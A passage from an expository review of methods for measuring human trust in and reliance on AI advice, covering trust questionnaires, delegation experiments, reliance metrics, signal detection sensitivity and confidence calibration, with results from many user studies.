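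*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with the decision it was supposed to represent. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. It explained each decision with either four photographs of plates it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant saw both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session.

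In the first experiment, the 183 people in the analysis knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's decision. In the second, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

| Task | Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI | Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
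| Predict the AI | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Predict the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decide about the fat | Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decide about the fat | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Decide about the fat | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decide about the fat | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

From the prediction task alone, a researcher would have concluded that the two formats work equally well and that people prefer the similar plates. The ratings in the second experiment favored the ingredient list, but people rejected the AI's mistakes much less often with that list than with the similar plates. Explanations did help overall. People answered 46% of the questions correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone, and 74% with explanations.

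The 15-point difference on the AI's mistakes comes from 65 people who saw only about three wrong recommendations with each format. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. People preferred the format that helped them less when the AI was wrong, but the two formats led to nearly the same overall accuracy because the AI was usually right.

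Buçinca and colleagues think the ratings reversed between the two tasks, which used the same photographs, because of differences in attention. To predict the AI's answer, people have to study its explanation, and they come to prefer the kind that takes less effort. Participants in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding. People deciding about the fat content can glance at the list, assume the AI is competent, and accept its recommendation.

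A third study gives this some support. Eleven people made the same decisions about fat while saying aloud what they were thinking. Eight preferred the similar plates and ten found them easier to understand, as in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. With eleven people this is only a suggestion, but asking participants to think aloud may change how they use explanations, which would be a problem for researchers trying to observe that use.

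### Trust and satisfaction questionnaires

In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published what is now the most widely used trust questionnaire, which they wrote for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements, five expressing distrust and seven expressing trust, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) worded the first as "The system is deceptive" and the eleventh as "I can trust the system". Researchers often change the wording to suit their study. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), for instance, replaced "the system" with "the automated decision aid".

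In 2023, Robert Hoffman and colleagues published a set of measures for explainable AI. It includes a trust scale, with statements such as "I am confident in the system. I feel that it works well", and a seven-item Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on which people say, for example, whether an explanation was understandable, complete and detailed enough.

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, for instance if people who agree with one trust item also tend to agree with the others. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A questionnaire can easily be reliable without being valid. In the heatmap experiment, Baer and colleagues used five items from the satisfaction scale, including one about understanding how the AI works. People's answers to the five items agreed well with each other, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.83. Their correlations with the ability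 to predict the AI were 0.24 or less. Even with only 55% of the heatmap in the right place, when predictions were hardly better than guesses, 37% of participants agreed that they understood the AI. Whatever the five items measured, it was mostly something other than demonstrated understanding. (With fully correct heatmaps the correlations were higher, at 0.28 to 0.43.)

#### Does the Jian scale work for AI?

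*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the Jian scale on 1,485 people, who each watched two videos. The videos showed a self-driving car or a chatbot that either worked well or failed. The failing car did not slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. The good chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the bad one averaged 2.00 and 4.81. The items were also consistent, with reliability coefficients of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust, where 1 is the maximum.

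This shows that the scale responds to how well an AI performs, but the test was easy. A scale that distinguishes a sensible chatbot from one that gives wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown, may still not distinguish two explanation formats for the same chatbot. Participants also only watched the systems and never had to decide whether to use their answers. One of the seven trust items is "I am familiar with the system", so a person's trust score can rise just because they have used a system for a while, even a bad one.

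Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues found that two separate scores fitted the answers better, and they advise researchers not to combine them. A person might trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust it for scientific references, and a single average would hide this. However, the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording alone could have produced the two groups of answers.

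#### People who agree with everything

Another problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that it amounts to about 10%. If every item is favourable to the AI, people with this tendency will seem to trust it. Almost all of Hoffman's trust items are favourable, so *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reversed the wording of three. For example, "The outputs of the system are very predictable" became "very unpredictable".

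The Jian scale already contains both trust and distrust items, but how much this helps depends on the scoring. Suppose someone answers 7 to all 12 statements. If the researcher reverse-scores the five distrust items and averages all 12, the result is (7 × 7 + 5 × 1) / 12 = 4.5, close to the midpoint of 4. With two separate scores, the same person gets the maximum for both trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues describe high trust together with high distrust as probably the most desirable pattern, because it can mean that a person knows what the AI is good and bad at. It can also mean that the person gave every statement the same answer regardless of content, so researchers who use separate scores should check for this before interpreting them.

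In many studies, researchers write their own items or ask a single question instead of using a tested questionnaire. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, used "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food". Such a question is quick and clearly about the task, but researchers can't check whether people would answer similar questions consistently, and results from different studies are hard to compare. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, describes a compromise: a three-item version of the Jian scale, on which scores differ between good and bad systems and predict whether people intend to rely on them.

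### When stated trust and behaviour differ

Intending to rely on an AI isn't the same as relying on it. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. After five practice mushrooms with an AI's predictions and explanations, participants got 20 new ones and could either decide on each themselves or delegate the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. They earned 15 points for a correct decision and lost 10 or 25 points for a wrong one, depending on their group.

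The AI was right about 16 of the 20 mushrooms, while participants were right in 55% of the decisions they made themselves. Delegating was therefore worth an average of 10 points per mushroom with the small penalty and 7 with the large one, compared with about 4 and −3 for deciding alone. Participants still delegated only 35% of the decisions. Yet in ratings at the end, most said they tended to trust the AI, and trusted it more than before the test.

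Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that delegation is the more accurate measure of trust. Scharowski and colleagues, who define trust as an attitude, would disagree, and their definition seems more useful here. Most participants knew little about mushrooms and had seen only five of the AI's predictions, so they may have made the decisions themselves out of caution. They may also have found classifying mushrooms more interesting than delegating the task.

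In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students relied heavily on AI even though they said they had little trust in it because of its made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weakness in mathematics. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less, partly because of social barriers. Improving the students' opinion of the AI's mathematics would probably have changed little, since that opinion wasn't why they used it.

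Other studies have found that attitudes predict behaviour weakly or not at all. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in a conversational AI. Only trust in its competence was related to whether people relied on what it told them, and the relationship was weak (standardised coefficient 0.21). In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed their behaviour when a reward was at stake.

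#### Three questions, one answer

People may not distinguish between the attitudes that researchers want to measure. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 UK participants 15 photographs of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Participants rated each prediction on sliders from 0 to 100 for how far they trusted it, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. Unlike trust, trustworthiness is in theory a property of the system, but the correlations between the three ratings were 0.87, 0.91 and 0.93.

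This is a problem for any study that reports trust and perceived trustworthiness as two separate benefits of an explanation. If a researcher can include only one slider, estimated accuracy seems the best choice, because it is the only one of the three with a correct answer. Ventura and colleagues could therefore pay a bonus for accurate estimates.

Participants also completed a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after the 15 cases. Different groups saw different sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set people saw explained about 6% of the variation in their case-by-case trust and 7% in their accuracy estimates, but only 0.2% in their final questionnaire scores. A general questionnaire at the end of a session therefore seems poorly suited to showing whether people noticed how good the AI's answers were, while ratings of individual cases do somewhat better.

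### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still useful. People can usually ignore an explanation or switch it off, so a format that they find confusing or tiring won't help them for long, even if it exposes many errors in an experiment. If two formats lead to equally good verdicts in the same time, the one that people find less exhausting is better. Researchers have to ask people which one that is, because verdicts and times don't show it.

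Buçinca and colleagues measured workload with a single question, "How mentally demanding was understanding how this AI makes decisions?" The question resembles an item in the NASA Task Load Index, a common workload questionnaire that also covers time pressure, effort and frustration. A low rating isn't always good, since the easiest way to reduce workload is not to check anything. The rating becomes informative when it is reported with a count of the errors people missed.

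Questionnaires and interviews are also the only direct evidence of attitudes. The students use AI heavily but don't trust it, and Raees and Papangelis point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. Such people might switch as soon as they have an alternative, and a researcher couldn't predict this from their behaviour alone. So there are good reasons to ask people what they think, but their answers don't reliably show which explanation makes them better at judging the AI. Lim and colleagues also found that some participants preferred the format with which the group found fewer errors.

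A higher trust score isn't necessarily better. One of Hoffman's items includes the sentence "I can count on it to be correct all the time". If the AI is right 80% of the time, the participants who agree most strongly get the highest score but have the least accurate view of it. Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to the AI's quality. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias.

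Researchers learn more by testing whether an explanation raises trust in a good AI and lowers it in a bad one. Suppose both AIs have a trust score of 4 without explanations. A format that raises both scores to 5 has made people like the systems more but hasn't helped them tell which is better. If another format raises the good AI's score to 5 and lowers the bad one's to 3, the average stays at 4, and a researcher who reports only the average would miss the improvement. To detect it, a study needs at least two AIs of different quality, or one whose right and wrong answers people rate separately.

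Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that even calibrated trust is too narrow a goal for many real decisions. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which path to take as a storm approaches. It recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker was right to trust the AI about the distance, but distance may have been the wrong thing to ask about, and waiting or turning back may have been better than taking either path. Benk and Sokol accept that calibrated trust is a sensible goal when the question and possible answers are clear, as in the tile problem. For a decision like the hiker's, a researcher would also need to find out whether the explanation helped the person see what else to consider.

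## Experiments in which people accept or reject AI answers

To test whether people accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, researchers give them a mixture of both and count how many of each they accept. Ratings and prediction tasks don't measure this.

### Two designs

In the concurrent design, which is simpler, people see the AI's answer immediately, with or without an explanation, and then decide. In the sequential design, they answer alone, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the sequential design in at least one experiment, and four used the concurrent one.

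The sequential design distinguishes people who rely on the AI from people who happen to agree with it. If someone sees the AI's answer to the tile problem and then says 60 square feet, their first answer shows whether the AI may have persuaded them or they had already made the same unit mistake. However, people may defend an answer they have already given, and many real users ask an AI because they have no answer of their own. Answering first may also make people think harder. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice, among the measures that improved reliance.

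Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had students answer each question three times to separate the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles each that involved finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. If the researchers had shown the answer and explanation together, they would have found a gain of nearly 12 points and might have credited some of it to the explanation. The experiment was small, though, and students who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

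### Eight outcomes and three definitions

In the sequential design, the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight outcomes. The table shows how these outcomes are classified under each of the three views that Raees and Papangelis describe. The last column gives invented results for 100 questions with two possible answers each.

| Own answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
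|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 |
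| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 40 |

Ten of the studies use the traditional view, in which people rely appropriately if they end up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, whatever their first answer was. Ten studies use the appropriateness view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement may be a coincidence and doesn't show that the person judged the advice. Only two studies use the dominance view, from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which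 is based on whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse. Its labels are confusing. For example, giving up a wrong answer for the AI's right one counts as "beneficial over-reliance".

The most common measures are these:

- **Over-reliance**: right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. In the example, 6 / 45 = 13%.
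- **Under-reliance**: wrong final answers despite right advice, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. Here, 12 / 45 = 27%.
- **Relative AI reliance**: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched. Here, 18 / 30 = 60%.
- **Relative self-reliance**: of the cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer. Here, 9 / 15 = 60%.

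The over-reliance formula counts only the 6 cases in which people gave up a right answer. The traditional definition also counts the 15 cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start. That brings the total to 21 of the AI's 30 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 70% instead of 13%. Readers comparing two studies have to check which definition each one uses.

The first two formulas also depend on how often the AI is wrong, because they divide by all disagreements. Suppose the 30 cases in which only the AI was right became 60, and people behaved as before. Over-reliance would fall from 13% to 8% (6 / 75), even though people would still give up a right answer for a wrong one just as often. The two relative measures would stay at 60%, because each is calculated either only from cases with right advice or only from cases with wrong advice.

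The relative measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, so they miss some explanations that work as intended. For example, a person might make the same unit mistake as the AI in the tile problem, then notice it on reading step 4.

### Better judgement or more willingness to accept

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to switch to the AI's answer more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. These explanations raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation.

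Signal detection theory helps to tell whether people have become better judges or just readier to accept. It needs two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that people accept, and the false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that they accept. The theory assumes that each answer gives a person a stronger or weaker impression of being right, and that the person accepts it if the impression passes some threshold. The impressions from right answers follow one bell curve and those from wrong answers follow another, lower down but equally wide. Two quantities then describe the person:

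- **Sensitivity**, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures discrimination.
- **The criterion**, c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], shows where the threshold lies. A negative value means that the person is inclined to accept.

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the theory to people using automated aids, defines d′ as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Someone who accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 0. Someone who accepts 93% and 69% also has a d′ of 1, but a criterion of −1. Both people distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the second is more willing to accept answers. In the payoff example, the user with the explanation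 accepted 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5.

A person who sees only four right answers may accept all of them, and d′ then cannot be calculated because z(100%) is infinite. A standard correction, used in, for example, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, which turns 4 out of 4 into 90%. Pooling everyone's judgements can also avoid this problem, but it usually makes d′ too small. Suppose one person accepts 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, and another accepts 31% and 7%. Both have a d′ of 1, but their pooled rates of 62% and 38% give a d′ of only 0.6.

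*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used a signal detection model to study how people take AI advice in ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, on average they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong (relative self-reliance). These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4, which indicates a slight ability to tell good advice from bad, and a criterion of about +0.6, which indicates a strong tendency to reject advice whether it was good or bad.

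That inclination made people less accurate. The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, so people would have been right that often if they had always switched to its answer. At the rate they actually switched, they were right only about 52% of the time. Berger and colleagues suggest not showing people the AI's answer. Instead, one person and the AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. This was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets and did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, though it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

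### Five conditions with exam problems

Palod and colleagues wanted to test explanations on people who couldn't solve the problems themselves. They recruited high school graduates, who had studied the subjects but weren't expected to manage problems from the engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged whether AI answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems were correct. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Everyone got the same four problems, plus four that the researchers drew at random from a larger set. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and reasoning traces, and other models wrote the summaries, post-hoc explanations and dual explanations. The researchers paid each participant $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

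Each of the five conditions had 25 people. The first two columns of the table show the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report, and the d′ and criterion follow from them. "False trust" is their name for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The last column shows what false trust would be if people behaved the same way but only 10% of the AI's answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Criterion | False trust, 50% wrong | False trust, 10% wrong |
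|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% | 8.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% | 7.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% | 7.4% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% | 7.1% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw any kind of explanation were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (they had a higher d′) than people who saw just the answer. Those who saw traces did as well as those who saw dual explanations, so the data don't support the paper's conclusion that only dual explanations really improve this ability. The two formats differed in their effect on the criterion: readers of dual explanations were no more inclined to accept answers than people without an explanation, whereas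 readers of traces were clearly more inclined to. With both dual explanations and summaries, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, although the paper describes dual explanations as the only format with this result.

The better format depends on the penalty for mistakes. In the earlier payoff example, the AI is right 70% of the time, accepting a right answer earns 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 2. People who behaved like the trace readers would earn 0.20 points per answer, and people who behaved like the readers of dual explanations would earn 0.19. Those who saw only the answer would earn 0.10, no more than they would by accepting everything. If accepting a wrong answer lost more than about 2.4 points, readers of dual explanations would score higher than trace readers.

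#### What false trust measures

Palod and colleagues found that people accepted a larger share of all answers when they saw traces or post-hoc explanations than when they saw the answer alone. They also say that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust, but by their own definition false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%. They attribute this high figure to participants knowing too little to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is the situation in which an explanation could help.

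False trust also depends heavily on the base rate. If w is the share of AI answers that are wrong, then

false trust = w × F / [w × F + (1 − w) × H].

The figures range from 41% to 47% when w is 50%, and from 7% to 9% when w is 10%, even though nobody judges any better. The order of the five conditions stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of F to H. The measure can therefore rank formats within one study, but comparisons between studies with different base rates are not meaningful. Palod and colleagues chose 50% deliberately, because false trust would be rare with a nearly perfect AI, whatever people saw.

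People can also have low false trust because they accept very few answers. If half the answers are wrong, a person who accepts 10% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones has a false trust of 33%, lower than that of any group in the experiment. But this person rejects 90% of the right answers and has a d′ of 0.36, lower than that of the trace readers. Palod and colleagues point out that a measure of misplaced trust isn't enough to show which explanation is most useful.

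#### How much could be chance

Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points. The margin is about 0.35 for each d′ and about 0.5 for the difference between two conditions. The largest difference, 0.42 between traces and the answer alone, is within that margin, so the experiment doesn't establish that any format improves discrimination or that one is better than another. Palod and colleagues describe some differences as significant but report no significance tests.

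Even these margins are optimistic, because they treat all the judgements as independent. Each person made eight of them, and half of all judgements were about the same four problems. If one of those four had an unusually convincing wrong trace, it would affect the results for the whole condition. Even if the judgements were independent, a reliable test for a difference of 0.4 would need about 80 people per condition.

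The results for smaller groups are weaker still. Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out, or couldn't solve the problem. Among those who thought they might work it out, verdicts were correct 64% of the time with dual explanations and 47% with the answer alone. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 59% with traces, 57% with dual explanations and 47% with the answer alone. Those who said they knew the solution did best without any explanation (80%) and worst with dual explanations (61.5%). The 61.5% appears to be 8 out of 13 or 16 out of 26, which is too small a sample to show that dual explanations confuse people who know the solution.

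People who read the traces accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they said had helped them understand the AI, and 36% of the others. They judged answers correctly 56% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 67% of the time when they did not. Traces that seemed helpful may have misled people. But people judged each answer before rating its trace, so those who had just rejected an answer may have been unwilling to call its trace helpful.

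### Explanations that mainly raise acceptance

The finding that explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, is older than reasoning traces. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier experiments where explanations had helped, and where figures could be compared, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one version of the hotel-review task, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. As with the random highlights, people could become more accurate just by accepting more of the AI's answers.

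Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered law school entrance questions. On all three tasks, people with AI help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Explanations did not significantly improve results beyond showing the AI's confidence, because the losses when the AI was wrong largely cancelled out the gains when it was right.

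In a pilot with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues also highlighted the evidence for the opposite verdict. This made people less likely to accept wrong answers, as the exam experiment with dual explanations would suggest. (Palod and colleagues modelled those explanations on the two-sided ones that Chenglei Si and colleagues had used for fact-checking.) But people were slightly more accurate overall when the highlights supported only the AI's verdict. The main study added a format that showed evidence for both sides only when the AI was unsure, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

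Explanations written by language models are more fluent than highlighted words, but this doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o gave every group a prediction. On each task, three of the four groups also received an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

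People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. No style changed accuracy significantly. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated right from wrong predictions and found that acceptance of wrong ones had risen as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more. An explanation of why a student will probably pass also gives the reader little to check, because nothing in the student's file can confirm that the student will pass.

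An explanation can raise accuracy without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and people accept 60% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Their verdicts are correct 56% of the time. If an explanation makes them accept 80% of both, their accuracy rises to 68%, although d′ is zero in both cases. With an AI that is right half the time, the same change would leave their accuracy at 50%.

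*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combines several kinds of input. Adding explanations raised the study's measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice didn't differ significantly between right and wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

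### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with links to sources, which chatbots also often provide. They gave 308 people eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, half had an explanation and half had sources, in every combination. The d′ values are calculated from the reported rates.

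| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The first two values are negative because people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. In an earlier part of their research, 16 people used ChatGPT freely on less tricky questions. They ended up agreeing with it in 33 of the 34 cases in which its first answer was right and in 9 of the 13 in which it was wrong, for a d′ above 1. A d′ therefore depends on the questions as well as the people, and comparisons between formats are fair only if the questions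 are the same or assigned at random.

Assignment was random in this experiment. Without an explanation, sources raised d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, by about 0.5, well beyond the margin of error of roughly 0.3. Explanations raised it by less than 0.2, which could be chance, and mostly made people more likely to agree with the AI. When people already had sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%, which undid much of the benefit of the sources.

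Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, against 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of those that chatbots provide.

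Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in ways that revealed the error. In one, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. The researchers hadn't created the contradictions on purpose, so the comparison is between different questions, and something else about those three may have made people suspicious.

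### When the argument can be checked

Of these experiments, the one by Cohen and colleagues showed the clearest benefit from explanations. Eighty students, 20 in each of four conditions, answered ten logic questions from the law school entrance exam with help from an AI that was right on six. One group saw explanations from GPT-5, which had also supplied the answers, another saw expert-written explanations taken from the study by Bansal and colleagues, and a third saw the probability that the model assigned to each option.

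| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanations agreed with more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so their improvement didn't come only from being more willing to accept answers. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

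"Corrected" means that a student rejected the AI's answer and found the right one. A student who rejected it and chose another wrong option doesn't count, so the table doesn't give the false-acceptance rate needed for d′. Cohen and colleagues report identical statistical test results for accuracy and corrected errors, and one is probably a copying mistake. The difference in accuracy is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is based on only ten questions.

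On visual puzzles, the same kind of explanation had no clear benefit. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten puzzles each, again with six right and four wrong AI answers. Students without AI help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who read a model's explanation agreed with 84% of the right answers but corrected only 16% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group. Those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, though the difference fell just short of significance.

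Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems. A reader can compare a written argument with the passage it is about, sentence by sentence, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture before checking it. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. But different AIs explained the two tasks, and GPT-5's explanations of the written problems may simply have been better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations of the puzzles. Claude had such trouble counting shapes that the researchers sometimes had to give it the numbers. An experiment would need explanations of equal quality for both kinds of problem to separate these two possibilities.

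## Experiments that ask people how confident they are

Two people may both accept the answer to the tile problem, one with certainty and the other after almost rejecting it. Researchers can see this difference in confidence ratings but not in plain verdicts. Ratings therefore give more information per question, provided that researchers know what the confidence refers to and whether people report it honestly.

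### Confidence in what?

Suppose the AI answers "60 square feet" with a stated confidence of 90%. The user's confidence in the AI's answer is only 20%. The user works out 48 square feet instead, and their confidence in this final answer is 40%.

If people only have to accept or reject the AI's answer, their confidence in that answer determines their confidence in their decision. For example, a 20% chance that the AI is right means 80% confidence in rejecting its answer. When people have to supply an answer themselves, the two measures can change independently. An explanation that exposes the false conversion at step 4 should lower the user's confidence in the AI's answer of 60. It may also lead the user to replace 48 with the correct answer, 50, and feel surer of it. A finding that explanations raised confidence can therefore be a good or bad result, depending on what the researchers asked.

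The AI's confidence also comes in several forms: a phrase ("I am fairly sure"), a number the model writes, or a figure that researchers calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next pieces of text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these don't measure the same thing, and that models are mostly overconfident when they put their confidence into words. Another survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), describes evidence that long reasoning traces can improve a model's answers while making it worse at assessing them.

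### Four measures

Suppose a person gives a confidence between 0 and 1 for each verdict, and the researcher marks each verdict 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Four measures are common:

- **Calibration bias** is average confidence minus the share of verdicts that are right. A positive value means overconfidence.
- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups the verdicts into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9. In each bin, the researcher takes the difference between average confidence and the share right, ignoring its sign, then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts.
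- **The Brier score** is the average of (confidence − outcome)². Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.
- **The area under the confidence ROC curve (AUC)** is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

To draw the curve behind the AUC, the researcher tries every cut-off between "sure" and "unsure". For each cut-off, they plot the share of right verdicts that count as sure against the share of wrong verdicts that count as sure.

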